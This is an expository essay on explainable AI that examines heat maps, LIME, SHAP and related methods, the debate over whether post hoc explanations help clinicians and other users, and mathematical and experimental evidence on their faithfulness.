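# Explainable AI: whether explanations help the people who use AI systems, and when approximate explanations do more harm than good

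## What an AI explanation is, who reads it, and how its value is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people why an artificial intelligence model produced a given output. It exists because many accurate models are black boxes. For example, a neural network that analyzes medical images computes a diagnosis from pixels using millions of numerical weights, and even its makers cannot find the reason for the diagnosis by reading those weights. An explanation might help the people who build a model find and repair its faults, and help the people who receive its advice decide whether to follow it. But most explanations of black boxes are approximations, and a convincing approximation can lead someone to accept a wrong answer that they would otherwise have questioned.

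Suppose a model analyses a chest X-ray and reports a probable pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Next to this finding, the software shows the same X-ray with a red patch low on the left side, meant to mark the region that most influenced the finding. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, call this sort of heat map the "prototypical example" of an explanation in clinical AI.

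A radiologist will be inclined to believe the model if the heat map highlights the fluid, but not if it highlights the patient's shoulder. This assumes that the highlighted patch marks what the model used. In October 2022 Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta published a test of seven common heat-map methods on ten conditions that doctors diagnose from X-rays. The maps did worse than human experts at locating the disease, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reported that some clinics were already using such maps as a quality check on AI readings. The researchers suspected that low resolution was the cause, according to The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark*. The methods compute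 a grid of 14 by 14 cells and stretch it over an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels wide, which can be too coarse to show a small lesion.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output. A confidence score does not meet this definition because it indicates only the model's level of confidence in its output. However, *Evaluating Explainability*, a January 2026 framework for medical imaging, counts confidence ratings as explanations.

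A developer can build an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough to be its own explanation, or use a complex model and run a separate procedure after training to explain it. The second method produces a post hoc explanation, which approximates what the model does. The table gives an invented example of each common type of explanation.

| Type | What the reader sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
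| Inherently interpretable model | The whole model, such as a short rule list or a scoring table | Stroke risk: one point for age over 75, one for high blood pressure, two for an earlier stroke |
| Feature attribution (post hoc) | A number for each input feature: its share in the output | Diabetes risk 40%: glucose adds 15 points, body-mass index adds 8, age takes off 3 |
| Saliency map (post hoc) | A feature attribution for images, drawn as a heat map over the pixels | The red patch on the X-ray |
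| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to change in the input for the output to change | "With £4,000 more income, the model would have approved this loan" |
| Chain of thought | The step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer | "Fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis, so the patient needs urgent tests" |

The category "inherently interpretable" is less clear-cut than the table suggests. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposed a strict test, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A five-line scoring table passes, but a linear model with thousands of features and a very deep decision tree both fail, although textbooks call both interpretable. Parts of a model can also mislead even when they are readable. In Lipton's example, a linear model predicting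 flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Two properties of an explanation matter more than its format. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. An explanation can have either property without the other. A red patch on the patient's shoulder is implausible, but it may faithfully show how a bad model works, which would be useful to a developer. A plausible red patch on the fluid may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a review from July 2026, describes how a little baseline noise or a shifted electrode can move the highlighted part of a heart trace while the model's prediction stays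 the same. It also warns that clinicians may accept a wrong classification because an appealing picture comes with it. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, from October 2026, notes that language models can also write fluent rationales that do not match the computation behind the answer.

Users sometimes recognize that an approximate explanation could mislead people. In February 2026, *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* described a design study in which physicians tried several explanations for a system that advises on ventilator settings. One explanation gave simple rules that approximated the model. The physicians wanted it removed because they thought it would make the system look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced staff might learn rules from it that nobody had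 clinically validated. One wrote "False security" on the form. These are opinions about what colleagues would do, not measurements of it.

### Three readers of the same explanation

A developer is someone who builds, tests or audits a model and can change it or stop its release. An end-user is someone who receives a model's output and decides whether to act on it. An affected person, such as a loan applicant, is the subject of a decision that someone else makes with a model's help. The same heat map differs in value to these three groups because they can use it in different ways.

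A developer can compare a thousand heat maps. If two hundred of them highlight a hospital's label in the corner of the film, she can mask the label, check whether the predictions change, and retrain the model if they do. A few misleading maps only waste some of her time, because she uses the maps to decide what to test and relies on the test results. A radiologist assessing one patient has a single map and can't run such tests or retrain the model. She can only accept or reject the model's verdict, and if the map misleads her, no later step in the procedure will catch the mistake.

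The usefulness of an explanation also depends on the kind of error. The 2020 paper *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that explanations help doctors resolve disagreements with a model, whether the doctor or the model is wrong. It concedes that this will work mostly for systematic errors, since random errors are much harder to identify. This limits the benefit to doctors, because systematic errors recur and the person best placed to spot them is someone who sees many cases, usually the developer.

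People affected by an AI system's decision want a different kind of explanation from other readers. Lipton argued that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false and offers a way to have the decision changed if they are. "Your debt ratio was too high" meets the first condition because a loan applicant can check it. A counterfactual explanation also tells her what to change. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) questions whether explaining the algorithm's mathematics is enough for patients, and emphasizes how developers collected the data and which features they left out.

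### Where the dispute came from

Researchers have tried for decades to make AI systems explainable, but the present field took shape in 2016, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up a programme on explainable AI. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) credit the programme with pushing post hoc methods into the mainstream, while inherently interpretable models became an afterthought. They say its central aim was users' trust. The European Union adopted its data protection regulation also in 2016, and many read a "right to explanation" into it.

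Lipton questioned the aim in an essay, also from 2016, before the funding had produced much. He observed that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and that they gave incompatible reasons for wanting interpretability. One reason was trust, but if trusting a model means being confident that it performs well, then measuring its accuracy is enough and an explanation is unnecessary. Lipton thought people ask for interpretations when a model's test score leaves out something they care about, such as whether its decisions are legal or whether it will still work once conditions change. That is a good reason to want an explanation, but the explanation they get may not supply what the score left out.

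In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published an article in *The Lancet Digital Health* on the "false hope" of current approaches to explainable AI in health care. Their argument, as later papers restate it, is that explanations can be informative about how a model behaves across many cases, but a doctor with a single patient has no independent way to tell whether an explanation explains that prediction correctly. She can only compare it with what she would have expected, so her judgment of it rests on an intuition that nothing has justified. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2022) concludes that in psychiatry, post hoc methods cannot at present provide the reasons behind an individual prediction. Boris Babic and colleagues published a companion critique in *Science* in July 2021. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not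 what they appear'* quotes their term for what post hoc explanations give the reader, "ersatz understanding".

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) wrote the most direct reply, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, and a journal published a revised version in December 2025 (Cinà and colleagues, 2025). They accept most of the facts, including that explanations can be wrong and that users prefer the ones that confirm their beliefs. But they point out that researchers also misuse p-values, and nobody abandons significance testing because of that. They argue that the remedy is training.

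For the single patient, they answer that the objection applies mainly to images. One pixel means nothing by itself, so when a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot know whether the model responded to the kidney or to some accidental feature of the same region. In a health record, each entry has a plain meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body-mass index, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds. She can also notice when the model has treated a lab result that worries her as harmless.

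Explanations that name clear features can help an expert spot a model's mistake, but only if they faithfully show what the model relied on. Lipton cites a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. A doctor who saw asthma listed as lowering a patient's risk would have reason to object. But a list that names glucose and body-mass index looks sensible whether or not the model relied on them, so clear features make it easy to judge whether an explanation is plausible and do little to show whether it is faithful. Images, where heat maps are used, don't offer clear features of this kind.

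The other criticism is that doctors should ask for clinical trials instead of explanations. Cinà and colleagues call this a false choice, because trials are slow and expensive, and explanations can weed out implausible models before anyone runs one. In the 2022 version of their paper, they wrote that explanations lead to the rejection of "the vast majority of models" before testing, but in the 2025 version they wrote that models "may be discarded" for this reason. They first called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control", and later a useful tool. In the 2025 version they also omit the claim that explainable AI had already improved clinicians' diagnoses, and they advise using a simple interpretable model whenever possible. Cynthia Rudin gives the same advice, and argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black-box models at all, even when they come with explanations.

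Two reviews found the wider debate divided. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) found 44 papers that took a position on whether medical AI must be explainable, of which 17 said yes and 27 rejected a general requirement. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers and found neither consensus nor a trend over time. Much of the opposition goes back to Alex John London's 2019 argument that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands because trials show they work, so it would be a double standard to ask more of software. Defenders of explanation reply that a drug that works in one hospital usually works in the next, whereas a model may not. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists in development but then could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Blackman and Veerapen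 are not persuaded by this example, with some reason, since it exposes a gap in the training data and testing that a heat map on each image would not have closed.

Afroogh and colleagues, including Ghassemi, argue in a 2026 paper that expert verification of outputs should replace post hoc explanations meant to build users' trust. They accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging. So the critics largely accept that explanations help developers, and the dispute is mostly about end-users deciding individual cases. Experiments can measure whether explanations improve those decisions.

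### What counts as help

Overreliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A simple calculation connects the two to accuracy. Take a task with two possible answers, "effusion" or "no effusion", and a model that gives the right one with probability p. To reject the advice is to choose the other answer, so the user is correct when she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. If she accepts right advice at rate r and wrong advice at rate w, her accuracy is

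p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w).

Now add an explanation that raises acceptance of right advice by a and acceptance of wrong advice by b. Her accuracy changes by

p·a − (1 − p)·b.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so that over 1,000 X-rays it gives 800 right verdicts and 200 wrong ones. Without heat maps, a radiologist accepts 85% of the right verdicts and half of the wrong ones. She accepts 680 right verdicts and rejects 100 wrong ones, so she is correct on 780 images. The heat maps then raise both acceptance rates by five percentage points (a = b = 0.05). She accepts 40 more right verdicts and 10 more wrong ones, so she is correct on 810 images, and her accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. But the gap between her two acceptance rates is still 35 points, so she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Her accuracy rose because she accepted more verdicts from a model that is usually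 right, and a line praising the model at the top of the screen might have had the same effect.

The result can even look like complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. The radiologist with heat maps scores 810 and the model alone scores 800, so the pair meets this definition if she would score below 800 unaided. The pair outscores the model because her correct rejections of its answers (90) now outnumber her mistaken ones (80), even though she has not become any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

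Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. The heat maps removed 40 wrong rejections and added 10 wrong acceptances, so their net effect is harmful if a wrong acceptance does more than four times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Suppose the hospital uses the model to clear healthy patients. A wrong acceptance then sends a sick person home, while a wrong rejection leads to an unnecessary second scan. Few hospitals would consider a missed illness only four times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Whenever a and b are equal, the threshold is p/(1 − p), which is nine for a model that is right 90% of the time and one and a half for a model that is right 60% of the time.

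To estimate a and b, an experiment needs a group that receives the advice without the explanation. Comparing doctors who work alone with doctors who receive both doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. If the model is good, the advice alone will probably improve decisions, and the improvement will look like an effect of the explanation. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study that tested advice with and without explanations. Fraud analysts at a financial company judged real past transactions, some with only the model's score and some with a post hoc explanation as well. None of the three explanation methods improved on the score alone.

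Asking users whether explanations helped them is not a reliable way to measure whether they did. In another experiment from the same research group, participants worked on a stand-in for matching submitted papers to reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods believed the highlights were useful, but they made worse decisions than people without them.

An experiment also has to include enough cases in which the advice is wrong. If the model is always right, the experiment can't measure b, and any explanation that makes people more compliant will look like a success. With twenty cases and a model that is right 80% of the time, each participant sees about four errors, so one changed answer moves their measured overreliance by 25 percentage points. Experimenters often add errors to deal with this, which is sensible, but it changes p and can reverse the finding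 on whether an explanation helps. If an explanation increases acceptance of good advice by 2 points (a = 0.02) and of wrong advice by 6 points (b = 0.06), it lowers accuracy by 2 points in an experiment where half the advice is wrong. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the same behaviour raises accuracy by 0.4 points, despite the larger increase in overreliance.

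## What mathematics and technical tests show about approximate explanations

An explanation can help someone tell right advice from wrong only if it contains information about how the model reached its output. Researchers can check this without recruiting participants by comparing the explanation with the model, using either proofs that cover whole classes of models or experiments on particular ones. Much of this work concerns feature attributions, and LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for computing them.

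### How LIME and SHAP compute an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one input, much as a winding road is nearly straight over any ten metres. LIME looks for that simple local behaviour by running the model on many inputs and recording the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internal workings.

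Suppose a model f reads a 40-word email and classes it as spam. LIME explains the verdict in five steps:

1. It represents the email as a list of 40 ones, one for each word. Changing a one to a zero deletes that word. (For an image, the units are patches of similar pixels, and a zero greys out the patch.)
2. It creates thousands of variants by deleting words at random.
3. It runs f on every variant and records the output.
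4. It weights each variant by its closeness to the original, so an email that has lost two words counts for more than one that has lost thirty.
5. It fits a linear model g to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of words, such as six. The reader sees those six words and their coefficients.

In symbols, the explanation of input x is

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], over all g in G.

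G is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L measures how badly g matches f on the variants. For linear explanations, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z is a variant, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and D is its distance from the original. Someone has to choose σ, which sets how fast the weights shrink with distance.

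Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that this method fails in some cases. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because every patch has that tone. If f curves sharply even close to the input, no linear g will fit it. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They considered the method fairly robust to the random sampling in step 2, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

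Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form: a starting value plus one number for each feature. Their own method, SHAP, takes its numbers from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players. SHAP starts from the output the model would give on average if it knew none of the features. It then adds the features one at a time and notes how much each one changes the expected output. Since the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The number for feature i is

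φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

F is the full set of features, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out i. The difference in the second bracket is what feature i adds when the model already has the features in S. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of this form meets three conditions: the numbers add up to the model's output, features absent from the input get zero, and a feature's number doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. This is a mathematical advantage over LIME, whose usual settings can violate the first or third condition. But a division that meets all three conditions may not answer the reader's question.

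The number of sets S doubles with every added feature, and a model with 30 features has over a billion combinations. Software therefore estimates the Shapley value from a sample of them. Most models also can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other cases, often on the assumption that the features are independent.

### One explanation, three models

An explanation can go wrong even when its arithmetic is exact, as an example with two features shows. Suppose a hospital model outputs 1, a sepsis alert, if a patient has both a fever and a fast pulse, and 0 otherwise. The patient whose alert is being explained has both signs, and the baseline is a patient with neither.

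The two features can be added in two orders. If fever comes first, adding it leaves the output at 0, and adding the fast pulse then raises it to 1. If the fast pulse comes first, the output rises only when fever is added. Each feature contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so SHAP gives each 0.5.

Now a nurse discovers that the thermometer was faulty and the patient has no fever. She looks at the explanation, sees that fever supplied half of the output, and concludes that half the case for the alert still stands. She is wrong. Without the fever the model's output is 0. Two other models would have given her exactly the same explanation:

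| Rule the model follows | SHAP value of each sign | Output with both signs | Output without fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert requires both signs | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either sign is enough | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Each sign adds half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The nurse's inference is correct only for the model in the last row, and she could not have told from the explanation which of the three models she was using. SHAP correctly divides the total fairly among the features, but she wanted to know what happens when one feature goes away. In the "both signs" model, the effect of losing either feature is 1. These two effects add up to 2, but the SHAP values must add up to 1, so they can't represent both effects.

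LIME's result for the same model depends on σ. If all four combinations of signs are weighted equally, the best-fitting line gives each sign a coefficient of 0.5, as SHAP does, and predicts 0.75 for the patient in question, whose true output is 1. If σ is small, the combination with neither sign gets almost no weight, and the coefficients approach 1. These coefficients correctly indicate that losing either sign switches off the alert, but they also imply an impossible output of −1 for a patient with neither. With a small σ, LIME would also distinguish the other two models, with coefficients near 0 when either sign is enough and 0.5 when each adds half. A cruder method can therefore be more useful for the nurse's question than one with stronger mathematical guarantees, if someone has chosen the right setting.

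The same difficulty affects scores that rank features over a whole dataset. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) notes that how much a feature adds to a model's predictive power generally depends on which other features the model already has, so one number per feature often can't represent it. The paper says a crude approximation may still give users some insight.

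### Does an approximation have to be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", whichever method produces them. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and people could use it instead of the black box. So any explanation that someone needs in addition to the black box must differ from it on some inputs. If an explanation is correct 90% of the time, the reader doesn't know whether the case in front of her belongs to the other 10%.

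Ribeiro and colleagues had accepted the premise two years earlier, writing that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. They settled for fidelity near the input. This is a fair answer to the logical part of Rudin's argument, because an explanation that is wrong for some inputs can still be right for the one being explained. A narrow claim can even be completely true without being able to replace the model. For example, "Without the fever, this model would not have raised the alert" is a fact about the model in the first row of the table. The practical part of Rudin's argument is harder to answer, because a reader with a single explanation usually can't check it.

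Rudin also points out that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while giving false reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race was a factor in it, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well use only age, criminal history and other factors that are correlated with race. A rule that includes race could then predict the scores fairly well without describing how COMPAS calculates them. She therefore prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions".

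Heat maps leave out most of what a reader would need. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Readers can't see this similarity when a paper prints only the map for the correct label.

Rudin argues that replacing black boxes with interpretable models need not reduce accuracy. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, predicts arrests about as well as a model with three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more by examining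 its models to find and correct errors in the data. The organizers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but Rudin reports that interpretable models did equally well.

She also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. Finite data usually allow many different models to reach nearly the same accuracy, and she conjectures that if these models are numerous and varied enough, they probably include a simple one. Her evidence comes mainly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. It shows that developers working with such data should try a simple model first, which many didn't do at the time, but not that simple models suffice for every kind of data.

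Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text, because a single pixel or letter means very little. Rudin concedes that such models can take a lot of computation and expert labour, and that nobody has a clear definition of interpretability for images. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of stored photographs. It classes a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head resembles one stored head and the throat resembles one stored throat. She reports that it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived it from, though harder to train. The comparison is part of the model's actual computation, which makes it more informative than a heat map. However, the network learns its measure of resemblance from data, so a reader still can't see why two throats count as alike. Text is harder still, because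 no one has an interpretable equivalent of a large language model. Language models can write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not reflect how they produced the answers.

The other reply to Rudin is that an approximation can be good enough for a stated purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts they had held back for testing, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The exact coefficients hardly mattered, because once the researchers knew which words to look for, they could count them. They found "Posting" in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of the posts containing it were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fix the model, which then relied on the names of people who posted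 often. Rudin herself allows that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed that a network for reading X-rays was responding to the printed word "portable". In both cases the explanation only had to suggest where to look, and a developer could then check the data.

### What attributions reveal about a model's behaviour

The table of three models gives only one example of the ambiguity, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) proves that it is general. The paper considers someone who sees only the attribution and has to answer a question about how the model behaves near the current input, such as whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's score or whether the model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

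Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate effects, each feature gets the number it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

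The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to follow any path made of straight segments outside that range, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

Under these assumptions, any way of answering the question from the attribution satisfies

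specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Suppose a user wants to know whether income affects the output near the applicant's present income. Her sensitivity is the rate at which she detects an effect that exists, and her specificity is the rate at which she correctly reports that there is none, both in the worst case over the possible models. If her sensitivity is 70%, her specificity is at most 30%, which she could match by guessing "effect" at random 70% of the time. So for some model in which income has no effect nearby, she will report one at least 70% of the time.

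The proof is easiest to follow for a loan model that uses income alone. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score over the baseline. Suppose she earns £30,000 and both her score and the average are 0.5. The attribution is zero whether the score is rising steeply, falling or flat at £30,000, yet a reader will conclude that income doesn't matter. A different model could match this one exactly near £30,000 but give different scores to people on £90,000, which would change the average and therefore her attribution. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

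Researchers do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem means that the near-zero values were not sufficient grounds for this conclusion, though it may still be true.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that these failures extend beyond the awkward pairs of models constructed in the proof, which training on real data may seldom produce. First, they took a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, and proved that under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution has the opposite sign to the true slope at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They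 computed attributions for 20 inputs and found the true answers by moving each feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost throughout. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

The image result deserves some caution because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature. Radiologists look at patches, and a heat map could be uninformative about single pixels but still informative about patches. The results for tables are more troubling. Cinà and colleagues defended explanations on the grounds that entries in health records have a plain meaning, but that meaning doesn't help if the number next to an entry doesn't indicate how the model responds to it.

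The theorem doesn't rule out several uses. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient answers questions about very small changes, since it is the slope at that point. Features that take only a few values, such as yes or no, fall outside the formal statement, though the sepsis example shows that similar trouble can arise with them. A user who can run the model again doesn't need an attribution, because she can change the feature and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes to be reliable. About 20,000 runs can detect whether a 5% change in ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. For a single feature, the same formula gives 92% sensitivity after five runs.

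A developer can easily run the model five times. A hospital's software could too, if its designer had foreseen the nurse's question and added a button that reruns the model without the fever. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise people to define the question first and then compute its answer directly.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

An explanation of a model should at least change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input until the network had lost everything it had learned. In the second, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize more than 95% of the training labels, but its predictions on new images are no better than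 chance. If a heat map looks the same for a normally trained network and for one of these networks, it can't contain much information about what the normal network learned.

Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network, as did maps from GradCAM, a popular method that works from the network's last convolutional layer, so both methods passed. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values and produces crisper pictures, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

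The result for Integrated Gradients is more worrying for users. When the researchers scrambled the network, the signs of the values in the map almost immediately became unrelated to the original ones, so by that measure the map did respond. But a person could still make out a bird in its map after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies the slope by the input, which keeps the picture visible. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

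Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had influenced the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to it just as a trained network should, and a good method could produce similar maps for both. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided BackProp now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

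This shows that Guided BackProp does not always ignore the model. It is little help to someone who has to interpret ordinary images, where the map still looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to show which method is better, since both pass once it is made fair. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) continued the dispute.

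Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed for interpretability and reports that its maps changed greatly when the researchers scrambled its layers. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot establish that, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong regions. In the same way, SHAP's numbers depend on the sepsis model but still mislead the nurse.

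### When explanations of the same prediction disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on one prediction, but this is a less useful check when the methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

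Almost none of them expected the numbers to match, since LIME reports coefficients and SHAP reports shares of an output. They counted it as a disagreement when two methods picked different top features, ranked the features differently or gave them opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues developed measures of these disagreements. The simplest is the proportion of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. They then compared six methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model, and found that the methods often disagreed across kinds of model and data.

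They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The samples are small and the interviews rely on memory, but the participants used these tools regularly. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial of a loan and another in which it counted against the denial, and said that the prediction could be trusted with the first but not with the second. The danger is that someone who reasons this way judges the model by the more plausible explanation without checking which explanation is faithful.

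Two methods can disagree without either being broken. In the sepsis model, LIME with a small σ gives each sign a coefficient near 1 and SHAP gives it 0.5, and both are correct because they measure different things. Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful to the model. If we write the sepsis model as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives each sign 0.5, as SHAP does, and a nurse who consulted both SHAP and Integrated Gradients would be more confident in the same mistake.

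This limits what to expect from *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes letting developers control during training how much explanation methods disagree. Training for agreement will improve the explanations if it makes the model closer to linear, because attributions are accurate for linear models. But the methods may instead come to share an error, in which case the developer would no longer have their disagreement as a warning sign.

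To tell which explanation is right, a researcher needs to know the true reasons for a model's output, which in practice nobody knows. Krishna and colleagues describe ways around this. One is to compare explanations with a known truth, but this is rarely available in real applications. Another is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs, but people often use post hoc explanations because they have no access to the model. Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks have a known answer but are unlike anything a hospital would use. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, write that there is still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability.

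Afroogh and colleagues oppose post hoc explanations for users partly because, they argue, much as Rudin did, such an explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument treats fidelity as all or nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well LIME's line fits the nearby variants, which would measure fidelity, though only for those variants. The measure would offer little protection against people who want to hide what a model relies on, since they can make its explanations conceal it.

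Proofs and tests of this kind can show that the nurse would be wrong to infer an output of 0.5 from the sepsis explanation. Finding out whether nurses make this inference, and how explanations affect their decisions, requires studying people as well as models. The nurse might ignore the numbers. She might see the word "fever", remember that the thermometer had been unreliable and take the temperature again, in which case a misleading explanation would have led her to the right decision. Or a perfectly faithful explanation might reassure her so much that she stopped checking.

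## Developers looking for faults in prediction models

Developers use explanations to look for faults before a model reaches its users. The best-known evidence that this works is case reports in which researchers describe a fault that an explanation helped them find. Controlled tests, in which researchers plant a fault and ask other people to find it, have given much poorer results.

### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

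In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large healthcare project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. The project also tried a method that learns readable rules. One of these rules, which Lipton later used as an example, gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. These patients had done well only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent similar patients home.

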